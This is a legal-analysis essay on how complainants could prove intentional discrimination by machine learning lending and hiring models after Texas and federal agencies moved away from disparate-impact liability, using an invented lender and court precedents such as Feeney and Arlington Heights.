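# Proving that a machine learning model was designed to discriminate when unequal outcomes are not enough

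## What does the law require once unequal outcomes are not enough?

Lenders, employers and landlords use machine learning models to help decide whom to accept. These programs derive their rules from past examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Their decisions often affect groups unequally. For example, a lending model may turn down a larger share of Black applicants than white ones, or of women than men. Since the 1970s, American law has offered two ways to treat such a result as discrimination. A complainant can show that somebody meant to treat the groups differently, or that the practice harms one group more and lacks a good enough justification, whatever anybody meant. Since 2025, federal agencies have been abandoning the second approach, and Texas has written an AI statute that leaves it out. Where only the first is available, a complainant has to prove that the people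 who designed or chose the model did so at least partly to disadvantage a group.

### The Texas statute

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. The chapter it added to the state's business code, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. The intended discrimination must be of a kind that state or federal law already prohibits. A protected class is a group that civil rights law shields from discrimination, and the Texas definition includes race, colour, national origin, sex, age, religion and disability.

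Under the next subsection, which matters most for proof, a disparate impact (a heavier effect on one group) is "not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate." Unequal results therefore cannot prove intent alone, but nothing in the section excludes them as evidence, and a complainant can present them alongside other facts. The intent must also be to discriminate *unlawfully*. Other civil rights laws determine what is unlawful, so a complainant has to point to one of them. The neighbouring section, on constitutional rights, applies only where infringing those rights was the developer's or deployer's "sole intent". The legislators left the word "sole" out of the discrimination section, which suggests that a company could violate it even if it also had a legitimate motive.

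Two industries are largely exempt from the section. It does not apply to insurers providing insurance services if they are already subject to statutes on unfair discrimination or unfair practices in insurance, and the same exemption covers the developers of the systems those insurers use. A federally insured bank counts as complying with the section if it complies with all federal and state banking laws and regulations, so the Texas law adds little for banks beyond what federal law requires at the time.

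Only the state attorney general can enforce the ban, though licensing agencies may impose extra sanctions after a court has found a violation. A rejected applicant cannot sue under the chapter but can file a complaint online, after which the attorney general may demand documents from the company. If the attorney general then finds a violation, the company can avoid action by fixing it within 60 days and certifying the fix in writing. Penalties otherwise run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a court considers curable and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers uncurable, with up to $40,000 a day for a violation that continues. The legislature did not define "uncurable", and the term is hard to apply to a ban based on intent, because withdrawing a model does not change the purpose for which the company built it. Defendants also start with a presumption that they used reasonable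 care. They are not liable if somebody else misused their system, or if they discovered the violation through their own testing.

### Two kinds of discrimination

Lawyers call intentional discrimination disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait. A lender that asks women for a guarantor, but not men with the same income and credit history, commits disparate treatment. The reason for the difference makes it unlawful, and the complainant has to prove that reason.

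Disparate impact liability does not require proof of intent. It applies to a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more and lacks adequate justification. The founding case is the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Until 1965, Duke Power, an electricity company, confined Black workers at its plant in Draper, North Carolina, to the lowest-paid department. After that, it required a high-school diploma, a pass in two general aptitude tests, or both to enter the better departments. The requirements were the same for everybody, but the Court noted that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, according to the 1960 census. Although the lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose, the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful regardless of intent, because the company had not shown that a diploma or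 a test score was related to performing the jobs.

In 1991, Congress amended Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to include the disparate impact theory. Under this theory, a worker must first identify a practice and show that it disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary. The worker can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well and harm the group less.

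Defenders of disparate impact liability give two reasons for it: it addresses neutral barriers like those in Duke Power, and it reaches discrimination when the intent is hidden. A practice with a large unequal effect and no good justification may well have had a discriminatory purpose that nobody put in writing, and disparate impact let a court condemn the practice without deciding whether it did. Once a legislature or agency removes this form of liability, plaintiffs who suspect hidden intent have to prove it or lose.

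### Where federal agencies have dropped disparate impact

The change began with Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, in which President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. An executive order cannot amend a statute, but agencies can rewrite their own regulations and stop bringing cases, and several did both over the following eighteen months.

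The Justice Department was the first agency to rewrite its rules. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, and the department's regulations had long also banned practices that merely had a discriminatory effect. In December 2025 the department issued a final rule that removed the effects provisions and limited its enforcement to intentional discrimination, according to AJJCS's *DOJ Final Rule Eliminating Disparate Impact Liability* (2025). The Transportation Department followed in June 2026. Its secretary, Sean Duffy, said its regulations "prohibit only intentional discrimination", as reported in Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). In July the Education Department removed its effects provisions, which it had used mostly against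 school discipline policies. That rule took effect at once and without public comment, an unusual step for a change of this size, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Supreme Court had ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private people could not sue to enforce the Title VI effects regulations, so nobody else can take over when an agency gives up its own enforcement.

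Credit law bears most directly on automated decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars discrimination against credit applicants on grounds that now include race, sex, age and religion. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had since 1977 recognised disparate impact, which it called the effects test, and its official commentary applied the test to credit scoring systems. The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), removed the test in April 2026, and the amended regulation has been in force since 21 July.

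In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB bases its argument on the wording of the statute. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under Title VII, the age discrimination statute (by a plurality, in *Smith v. City of Jackson*) and the Fair Housing Act (in *Inclusive Communities*, 2015). On the bureau's reading, the Court looked each time for statutory language about effects. The credit statute has no such language. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, relied on committee reports from 1975 and 1976. The Senate report said that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide. The dispute is therefore over how much a committee report can add to a statute that doesn't mention effects. The Supreme Court has never decided that question for the credit statute.

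Two lawsuits have now put this question before the courts. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another advocacy group and two firms that analyse lending for disparities sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), so the new rule binds lenders while the case proceeds, and briefing runs until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the bureau. The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts filed the second suit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). A separate change may also make intent harder to prove. On 1 May the bureau dropped pricing and denial reasons from the data that small-business lenders must report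 (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*), and an outsider would want to compare those data across groups.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the credit statute against some non-bank lenders, took the broadest position. In its August 2026 *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the commissioners wrote that they would bring no disparate-impact claims in any context. They also concluded that their general power over unfair business practices does not cover discrimination, intentional or not. They object in principle to disparate-impact claims because nearly every policy affects some groups more than others, so a firm can protect itself only by balancing its results by race, which they consider discriminatory. The FTC announced that the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to approve the statement and agreements relaxing the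 terms of three earlier settlements with car dealers.

The commissioners nonetheless kept their power to bring disparate-treatment claims under the credit statute. They wrote that such claims allow them to "look behind the curtain" for discriminatory intent that a supposedly neutral policy conceals. A trained model with no input for race is about as neutral-looking as a policy can be, but the statement leaves open what an investigator would need to find to prove such intent.

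### Where disparate impact survives

Private plaintiffs can still use disparate impact in several areas. The administration has not repealed it, and Congress expressly codified it in Title VII, as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* stressed. A job applicant whom a screening model rejects can therefore sue the employer without proving intent. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, relied on these provisions in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). Her test for a model that scores CVs is whether it measures what the job requires, the same test the Court applied to Duke Power.

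The EEOC, which Burrows led, has since moved in the opposite direction. On 28 October 2026 it voted 2 to 1 to withdraw its 2012 guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records, according to *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026). It may also rescind its decades-old guidelines on hiring procedures. A proposal to do so has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawing guidance does not change the statute, but the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on law, now reads the Title VII provisions as covering only practices that probably reflect intent.

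Similarly, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) told its staff in September 2025 to focus first on intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed rescinding its disparate impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision would still stand, but judges would have to work out the details. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* argues that this would make the protections harder to enforce without ending them.

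States differ on whether unequal outcomes are enough for liability. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in joint guidance that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The owner of a model used in both New Jersey and Texas could therefore be liable for its unequal outcomes in New Jersey but only for intentional discrimination in Texas.

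### An invented lender and its model

A hypothetical online lender offers unsecured personal loans in Texas. It takes no deposits, so it is not a federally insured bank and cannot use the Texas exemption for banks. Its loans do not pay for homes, so the Fair Housing Act does not apply. It builds its own model, which makes it both developer and deployer. Unless a court reads the effects test back into the credit statute, anyone who challenges this lender's results has to show that it intended to discriminate.

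In one year the lender receives 8,000 applications from group A and 2,000 from group B, two groups that differ in a protected trait. The model does not take group membership as an input. The lender approves 60% of group A (4,800 people) and 45% of group B (900 people). At group A's rate, it would have approved 1,200 people in group B, 300 more than it did. These figures do not show why the gap exists.

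The lender's staff built the model in five steps. At each step, someone made a decision that could have had an innocent or a discriminatory reason.

1. The analysts chose the inputs, meaning the facts about each applicant from which the model calculates: income, existing debts, missed payments, time at the current address, postcode. Any of these can be a proxy variable, an input that is not a protected trait but carries information about one. An analyst might add postcode because it helps to predict repayment, or because group B lives in particular postcodes. Regulation B still treats the second as discrimination when a creditor designs or applies the criterion with that aim.

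2. They assembled the training data, the past cases from which the computer derives its rules. Here these were old loans whose outcome the lender already knew. Somebody decided which years and which branches to include and what to do with incomplete records. The lender has no repayment record for people it refused, so if it refused most of group B in the past, the data contain few group B loans, and those few may be unrepresentative.

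3. They defined the prediction target, the quantity that the model estimates. The obvious choice for a lender is whether the borrower stops paying within, say, two years. It could equally be a single late payment, or the profit on the loan, and groups that look alike on one measure can look different on another. The target together with the measure of error and any constraints makes up the objective, the full goal that the computer works towards.

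4. The computer then did its part. Write *x* for an applicant's inputs, *y* for what actually happened to the loan (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and *f*(*x*) for the model's estimate of the chance of default. Training is a search for the *f* that makes the average error between *f*(*x*) and *y* over the old loans as small as possible. No person writes the rules that result, and often no person can easily read them. But the analysts ran this search many times, with different inputs and settings, and so ended up with a set of candidate models. They compared the candidates on loans that they had held back from training, and a person picked one. Several may have been almost equally accurate while approving quite different shares of group B.

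5. A manager set the cut-off, the estimated risk above which the lender refuses. If the cut-off is *t*, the lender approves everyone for whom *f*(*x*) is at most *t*. A higher *t* means more loans and more defaults. It raises the approval rate in both groups, though seldom by the same amount, so the manager's appetite for risk also affects the size of the gap.

Any intent to discriminate lies with the people who decided what went into the search in the fourth step, what it aimed at and how to use its results, not in the search itself. Two lenders can therefore have the same model but different legal positions. Suppose an analyst at one lender included time at the current address because people who move often had defaulted more in the old loans. At the other, a manager asked for the same input after learning that group B moves more often than group A and that the input would reduce group B's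 approvals. If everything else is equal, both lenders end up with the same *f*, and each approves 4,800 people in group A and 900 in group B. Under disparate impact, both would have to justify the practice. Under disparate treatment, only the second has acted unlawfully, and no test of the finished model could show which lender that was.

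## Whose intent counts, and what state of mind is enough?

The manager who asked for an input because it would reduce group B's approvals is the easy case, if someone can prove that was the reason. Most people who build models have less clear reasons. An analyst may know that an input will reduce group B's approvals and add it anyway because it predicts default, or a team may never look at approval rates by group. People use the word "intent" for four different situations: a rule that openly uses a protected trait, a purpose to harm a group, knowledge that harm will follow, and recklessness about whether it will. American courts treat the first two as intentional discrimination. Knowledge alone is usually not enough, and recklessness is mostly a standard that scholars have proposed.

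### Rules that use the trait openly

Johnson Controls, a battery manufacturer, barred women from jobs that exposed them to lead unless they had medical proof that they could not have children. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the policy was disparate treatment because it openly sorted workers by sex. The company's aim of protecting unborn children made no difference, and the workers did not have to prove hostility towards women.

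British judges had reached a similar result a year earlier. Eastleigh council let people of pension age swim free, which then meant women from 60 and men from 65. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but he paid 75p and she got in free. The council only meant to help pensioners, but in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* the House of Lords found sex discrimination because he would have swum free if he had been a woman.

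If the invented lender had given its model group membership as an input, a complainant could rely on the same reasoning. The lender's staff would have chosen to include the trait, so it should not matter that a computer set the weight. Congress did allow a few practices that would otherwise count as disparate treatment. As the CFPB explains, the credit statute lets a lender consider age in a statistically sound scoring system, and ask about marital status to work out its legal rights against a borrower. But few lenders put a protected trait into a model, and the invented lender left it out, so a claim against it has to show a discriminatory purpose.

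### "Because of" or "in spite of"

The leading case on purpose is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Helen Feeney, a civil servant, got the second-highest mark in a 1971 exam for a state job but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans, because state law put veterans who passed ahead of everyone else. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The legislators must have known that the rule would mostly shut out women, but the Supreme Court upheld it. The Court said that discriminatory purpose means choosing a course at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. *Feeney* concerned the Constitution, which binds governments, but courts take a similar view of purpose under civil rights statutes. The amended commentary to Regulation B is close to *Feeney*'s definition and also depends on the lender's aim.

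Suppose three managers each approve the hypothetical lender's model, which accepts 900 people in group B. It would have accepted 1,200 at group A's acceptance rate.

The first manager wants fewer group B customers, perhaps because she thinks they phone the call centre more often and cost more to serve. If she keeps the variable for time at the current address in the model to hold their numbers down, she acts because of the harm, and the lender is liable even if she doesn't dislike them.

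Before the launch, the second manager reads a report that shows both approval rates and traces part of the gap to time at the current address. He keeps the input because the lender would make more bad loans without it. He knows as much about the consequences as the first manager, but he accepts them in spite of the harm, which is lawful under *Feeney*. The Court said that very predictable harm can support an inference of purpose, but that the inference is not proof. It could also matter if he had earlier dropped an equally useful input because it reduced group A's loans by 300. He would then be imposing on group B a loss that he had refused to impose on group A, and the difference in treatment would depend on the group.

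The third manager never asked for approval rates by group. She has neither knowledge nor, as far as anyone can tell, purpose, so the lender wins. But ignorance is not always a defence. In *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015), a clothing retailer rejected a Muslim applicant who wore a headscarf. The Supreme Court held that an employer that rejects an applicant to avoid accommodating a religious practice is liable even if it only suspects the practice, whereas one that knows about the practice but acts for other reasons is not. By the same logic, a manager who suspects that an input will reduce approvals for group B, and wants it to, is not protected by never checking the approval rates.

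### Recklessness

Some scholars want the law to reach the third manager too. Stephanie Bornstein, a law professor, proposed liability for "reckless discrimination" at work, and *Algorithmic Advertising Discrimination* (Blass, 2019) applied the idea to machine learning. An employer would be liable if it ignored a well-documented risk of bias and failed to take well-established steps against it, and the bias then occurred. Bornstein classes this as disparate treatment, which would leave employers less room to argue business necessity. Blass considers it the most promising route for people who challenge algorithms, because developers know that models can absorb bias, much as employers know that people can be unconsciously biased.

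People can run a risk without wanting the result, so the theory is hard to reconcile with *Feeney*. The Supreme Court has accepted less than purpose in one neighbouring area. Under *Davis v. Monroe County* (1999), a school that takes federal money can be liable if it is deliberately indifferent to one pupil's sexual harassment of another. But the school must actually know about the harassment, so the rule would not reach a manager who never looked.

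A complainant might also quote the CFPB's explanation of its new credit rule, which says that "reckless disregard for the law is a form of intentional behavior." The bureau was discussing punitive damages. The credit statute tells courts to consider how far a violation was intentional, and opponents of the rule argued that this implies some violations are unintentional. The bureau replied that the phrase could refer to degrees of intent, such as purposeful and knowing. The quoted sentence is hard to reconcile with the bureau's own commentary if it means that a lender can violate the statute through recklessness about harm. It makes more sense if the recklessness is about the law, as when a lender excludes group B on purpose and does not care whether that is legal.

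### How much difference the purpose must make

Proving a purpose is not enough if it changed nothing. Under the stricter test, *but-for* causation, the complainant has to show that the decision would have been different without the unlawful reason. Under the *motivating factor* test, it is enough that the reason played a part. The test depends on the law:

| Law | Test | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
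| Title VII, discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin at work | Motivating factor | Congress, 1991 |
| Title VII, retaliation against workers who complain | But-for | *Nassar*, 2013 |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | But-for | *Gross*, 2009 |
| Section 1981, race discrimination in contracts, including loans | But-for | *Comcast*, 2020 |
| Equal protection clause, which binds governments | Motivating factor, unless the government proves that it would have done the same anyway | *Arlington Heights*, 1977 |
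| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The Supreme Court has not decided | |

In *Comcast* the Court treated but-for causation as the normal rule unless Congress provides otherwise, which does not favour credit applicants. The CFPB's explanation of its rule quotes an appeals court on "motivating factor", but to make a different point, and the case was about religion at work. The Texas AI chapter has no causal test. Since it covers only discrimination that other laws prohibit, a court would probably borrow the test from whichever law the attorney general relies on.

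The choice of test matters for the invented lender, which refused 1,100 people in group B. Suppose that if the model had not used time at the current address, the lender would have approved 100 of them and nobody else's result would have changed. A refused applicant must prove that the first manager's purpose put the input into the model and that the input caused the refusal. Under the but-for test, 1,000 people fail on the second point because the lender would have refused them anyway. The other 100 could still fail on the first if the analysts would have included the input even without that purpose, because it predicts default.

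If this were a hiring model, Title VII's version of the motivating factor test would apply, and the complainants would only have to show that a discriminatory purpose played a part in the decision. The employer could then avoid damages by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway, but a court could still order it to stop discriminating and to pay the complainants' legal fees.

The second link is unusually easy to check in software, because an expert can remove the input, retrain the model and see who gets a different answer, which isn't possible with the manager's decision.

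### When several people build the model

One employee's discriminatory purpose can be enough to make a company liable. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), two supervisors resented a hospital technician's duties as an army reservist and reported him for breaking rules. A personnel manager who did not share their resentment relied on his file and fired him. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable because the supervisors had meant to get him fired and their acts had helped to cause it. A lender is in a similar position if an analyst adds an input to a model to exclude group B and tells an honest manager that it improves accuracy. The Court did not decide whether the rule also covers colleagues who are not supervisors, which matters here because many analysts do not supervise anyone.

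The opposite problem arises when no single person has the whole guilty state of mind. Suppose an analyst knows that using time at the current address as an input will reduce group B's approvals, and includes it for accuracy. A regional manager wants fewer group B customers but has nothing to do with the model. Together the two employees have both knowledge and hostility, but neither chose the input because it would harm group B. Courts have disagreed about whether to combine what different employees know. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees of the Bank of New England knew about a customer's cash withdrawals. In 2010 another refused to do this in a fraud case against a government contractor, because the company could then be liable even though no individual knew enough. Purpose is even harder to combine across employees than knowledge, because it is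 a person's reason for making a choice.

Machine learning encourages this kind of division. As Blass points out, one party may collect the data, another design the model and a third train it, without any of them showing biased intent. The Texas ban covers both developers and deployers, but each is liable only if it has the intent itself. A software vendor might have honest reasons for offering a setting that rewards stable addresses, and a client might switch it on to exclude group B. The client is then liable, and the vendor can use the Texas defence for developers whose customers misuse their systems. But a vendor that learns the client's reason and adjusts the setting until enough of group B drops out has adopted the client's purpose, even if it only wanted the contract. The client may also be liable for its vendor's conduct, or the vendor for its own as the client's agent. A federal judge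 let claims against the recruitment software company Workday go ahead on the theory that it acted as its clients' agent.

The intent also has to concern a group the law protects. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* describes a 2023 lawsuit against Harbor Group, a property company, and its vendor PERQ, whose leasing chatbot rejected applicants with government housing vouchers. Somebody had configured it to do so, but the Fair Housing Act does not protect people by source of income. The plaintiffs instead argued disparate impact on Black renters, who are more likely to hold vouchers, and the case settled. Without disparate impact, they would have had to show that somebody configured the chatbot to reject voucher holders in order to keep Black renters out.

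### When the model works out the rule itself

A harder case is a model that learns a harmful rule nobody wanted. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, compare AI programs to employees and other agents who act for somebody else, except that programs have no intentions of their own. They propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and hold its designers and users to an objective standard of reasonable care, whatever those people privately thought. The law sometimes considers people's actual state of mind because a stricter rule would deter lawful behaviour, such as speaking freely, but Ayres and Balkin argue that this concern does not apply to programs. They also think that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lighten anybody's duty.

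They work out the proposal for defamation and copyright, but the last point also applies strongly to discrimination. If a prejudiced loan officer turns away group B, the lender is liable. If the lender trains a model on his past decisions and then fires him, the same refusals may continue without anyone intending them.

However, Ayres and Balkin take their idea of intent from tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which treats people as intending a harm if they act knowing it is practically certain. Under that rule the second manager intended the gap of 300 loans, but under *Feeney* he did not. Courts could hardly adopt the tort rule under the Texas statute, where a disparate impact is not sufficient by itself to show intent, so legislators would have to change the law.

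One part of Ayres and Balkin's argument applies here unchanged. They would treat someone who writes a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, true or not, as acting with malice, because the prompt shows what its writer wanted. Suppose the invented lender has a language model read applications and recommend decisions. An instruction to refuse group B is an openly discriminatory rule, as in *Johnson Controls*. An instruction to prefer "settled" applicants is unlawful if the manager wrote it to thin out group B. But if she asked only for good borrowers and the system marks down names common in group B, her instruction is not evidence of a discriminatory purpose.

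Other scholars would go further with systems that pursue goals on their own. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. It would assign the consequences through the law of agency, without making the system a legal person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) likewise proposes a legal fiction for tracing blame through such systems. Neither idea would be easy to use in Texas, where the ban applies to a person who develops or deploys a system with intent to discriminate.

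### Does an intent standard suit AI at all?

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), Bathaee argued that intent tests break down when nobody understands the model. Courts infer intent from what people could foresee and from the emails and memos they wrote. If even a model's makers cannot predict its decisions, a court can infer little about their intent. Bathaee separates weak black boxes, where testers can roughly rank the inputs by importance, from strong ones, where they cannot do so even afterwards. Intent tests may partly survive for weak black boxes and mostly fail for strong ones. He would keep the ordinary rules where AI helps a person to decide. Where a system acts on its own, liability would depend on how transparent it is, what limits its makers set and how closely they watched it.

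This seems too pessimistic for discrimination cases. The invented lender's analysts may be unable to explain *f*, but they can run it on old applications and count 4,800 approvals in one group and 900 in the other. A gap can therefore be entirely foreseeable even when the model is a strong black box. The first manager's purpose can also be found in her own request, which she could have made before anybody trained the model. Opacity is a bigger problem when nobody can tell which input causes the gap, because it is then hard to connect any particular choice to the harm.

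Banks, Charles and colleagues, in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, call the intent standard "unworkable, if not incoherent" for AI. They distinguish a system that produces unequal outcomes, a system that does so through proxies for race, and a decision-maker who pays attention to the gap in order to reduce it. They write that only the last involves a human being considering race. If they are right, a law against intentional discrimination could mainly catch people who try to make models fairer. But they leave out the decision-maker who pays attention to the gap in order to keep or widen it, as the first manager does. The standard is coherent when applied to her. "Unworkable" is a better criticism, because a finished model may contain no trace of her reasons.

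In *When Machines Discriminate*, written for the Leadership Conference, a civil rights group, Bains argues that most AI systems are not deliberately designed to discriminate, so there is often no intent to find. He adds that when a system does sort people by a protected trait, secrecy and complexity can make this "exceedingly difficult, if not impossible" to detect.

The second argument is stronger than it looks. In American lawsuits, plaintiffs usually get a company's internal documents through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial, but they must first state a plausible claim. The Leadership Conference points out that disparate impact claims, which can start from outcomes, sometimes got plaintiffs far enough to find evidence of intentional discrimination. Without that route, plaintiffs may need evidence from the company's documents before they can get them through discovery.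 A public enforcer is in a better position; the Texas attorney general, for example, can demand documents after a single complaint.

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the new credit rule, most of them against it. Supporters argued that the remaining law is enough because a lender is still liable if it uses a proxy on purpose or adopts a neutral policy for a discriminatory reason. One industry commenter added that some of the evidence from a disparate impact claim could still help to prove disparate treatment. Opponents answered that intent is especially hard to prove for AI-driven models. The bureau replied that policies that are proxies or pretexts for discrimination remain unlawful, and that the loss of the effects test was Congress's choice. This reply is fair about what the law covers but hardly addresses the difficulty of proof. Industry commenters also asked the bureau to declare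 that statistical imbalances alone cannot establish disparate treatment, but it left the question to the courts.

Kim and Eisler, in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, come closest to an optimistic view. They argue that algorithms are easier to challenge than people, because an algorithm applies the same criteria to everybody and anyone with access can run it again under controlled conditions. But plaintiffs often do not know that an algorithm assessed them, and they cannot see results for whole groups. Kim and Eisler therefore recommend allowing testers to sue, requiring companies to report outcomes by group and giving regulators the right to audit.

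But Kim and Eisler are writing about disparate impact, and their case only partly carries over to intent. Rerunning a model can show that 100 people would have gotten loans without a certain input, but not why the input is there. They call algorithms "motivationally flat", meaning that a model has no mixed motives to sort out. That helps when only outcomes matter, but an intent claim requires investigating the motives of the staff. Their reforms would mainly produce outcome data, whereas exposing the first manager requires her messages and the records of what she saw before she decided. Better information also wouldn't help against the second manager. If he wrote down exactly what he knew and why he kept the input, and a court believed him, the lender would win.

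## How do courts infer intent, and how far do statistics go?

The manager who kept an input in the lender's model to hold down group B's approvals is unlikely to admit it. Courts therefore accept circumstantial evidence, facts from which a judge or jury may infer a purpose that nobody has admitted. American judges usually consider a list of factors when several people shaped a policy, and often use a three-step method when the decision was about one person. Statistics can help prove intent under either method, and in a few cases they have nearly been enough on their own.

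### The Arlington Heights factors

The list comes from the Supreme Court's *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp* (1977). A non-profit developer wanted to build 190 subsidised homes in a Chicago suburb where 27 of the 64,000 residents were Black. The village had zoned the land for single-family houses, and its board voted six to one against rezoning it. The Court held that the developer had to show that a discriminatory purpose was a motivating factor, and it named several kinds of evidence that could show this, without claiming that the list was complete. The case concerned the Constitution, but lower courts also use the list under civil rights statutes. The list fits model development fairly well, because building a model, like rezoning land, usually leaves a record of proposals, tests and approvals.

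Judges begin with the impact on each group. Occasionally the pattern is so stark that they need little other evidence of intent. In *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), Alabama's legislature had allegedly redrawn the city of Tuskegee from a square into a 28-sided figure, which removed all but four or five of its 400 Black voters and no white voters. A lending model that approved 60% of group A and almost nobody in group B would show a similarly stark pattern, but one that approved 60% and 45% would not. In *Arlington Heights*, minorities made up 18% of the area's population but 40% of the people whose incomes qualified them for the new homes. The Court accepted that the refusal to rezone arguably fell more heavily on minorities, but it still looked for other evidence of intent.

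The history of a decision matters most if it includes earlier acts with a discriminatory purpose. Suppose that until three years ago the lender told its loan officers to ask group B applicants for extra documents, and the managers who gave that instruction later commissioned the model. If the model refuses much the same people, a court could reasonably suspect that the managers intended this. The suspicion would be weaker if new owners had replaced those managers before work on the model began.

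Timing can be stronger evidence. The village had zoned the area for single-family houses since 1959, when it first adopted a zoning map. The Court said that it would have been "a far different case" if the village had switched to that zoning on hearing of the plan for integrated housing. For the lender, the model's version history can provide similar evidence. An earlier version, which did not use time at the current address, would have approved 1,000 people in group B. Suppose a manager sees that figure in a report on Monday and asks on Wednesday for that input to be added, and the next version approves 900. If defaults had not risen and nobody had previously shown any interest in addresses, the lender would have to explain why the request came that week.

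A departure from normal procedure may also suggest an improper purpose, but the claimant has to establish what was normal. Nobody in Arlington Heights had asked the village's own planner for an opinion on the project. The Court found this curious but gave it no weight, because the developer had not shown the planner's usual role. So a claimant who shows that nobody tested the address input on held-back loans before launch also needs to show that the lender tested its other inputs that way. The rule is awkward because a company that has never had a procedure cannot depart from one.

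Departures can also be substantive, when the factors a decision-maker usually considers important favor a different decision. The Court cited a case from Lawton, Oklahoma, where the city refused to rezone a site for low-income housing even though its current and former planning directors both testified that there was no zoning reason to refuse. The closest parallel at the lender would be a manager who insists on using an input after the analysts have advised that it does not improve predictions.

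Finally, courts look at statements from the time, such as minutes and reports. The board members had talked almost entirely about zoning. Some residents who opposed the project at public meetings may have been hostile to minorities, but the trial judge did not attribute their motives to the board. Similarly, a hostile message about group B from the lender's marketing staff does not show why an analyst chose an input, unless marketing influenced the choice. The trial judge also stopped the developer's lawyers from asking board members what motivated their votes, and the Supreme Court accepted this, partly because it is wary of judges probing the motives of other branches of government. A private lender's managers have no such protection, so a claimant's lawyer can ask them under oath why they wanted the input.

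The developer lost. The village had followed its usual procedures and even held two extra hearings. It had adopted its policy on where to allow apartments long before the developer appeared, and had applied it fairly consistently. A lender could defend itself in the same way with a written rule for choosing inputs that predated the model and that its analysts had generally followed.

### When the stated reason is that the model found it predictive

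The three-step method comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic, lost his job at an aircraft manufacturer in a round of layoffs. He then protested against the company's hiring practices, at one point by helping to block the roads to its plant with cars. When the company advertised for mechanics and he applied, it turned him down, citing the protest. The Supreme Court set out how such a claim should proceed:

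1. The claimant shows that he belongs to a protected group, that he applied and was qualified, that the employer rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason. It has to produce some evidence of the reason but does not have to persuade the court that the reason is true.
3. The claimant tries to show that the reason is a pretext, meaning a false explanation that covers up discrimination. The burden of persuading the court stays with the claimant throughout.

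Many courts have adapted these steps to credit cases. The federal appeals court in Chicago declined to do so in *Latimore v. Citibank* (1998), because a bank that refuses one borrower does not normally make the loan to another instead. Claimants in that court's circuit can still offer any ordinary evidence of intent.

A refused applicant in group B would have difficulty at the first step, because if "qualified" means that the model put her below the lender's risk cut-off, no refused applicant was qualified. She would do better to rely on requirements that the lender sets separately from the model, such as a minimum income. The lender can easily get past the second step by saying that the model estimated a high risk of default, partly because she had moved recently, which the model had learned to treat as predictive.

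This answer may be accurate but leave out why someone gave the model that input. To show pretext, the applicant has to challenge the lender's account of that choice.

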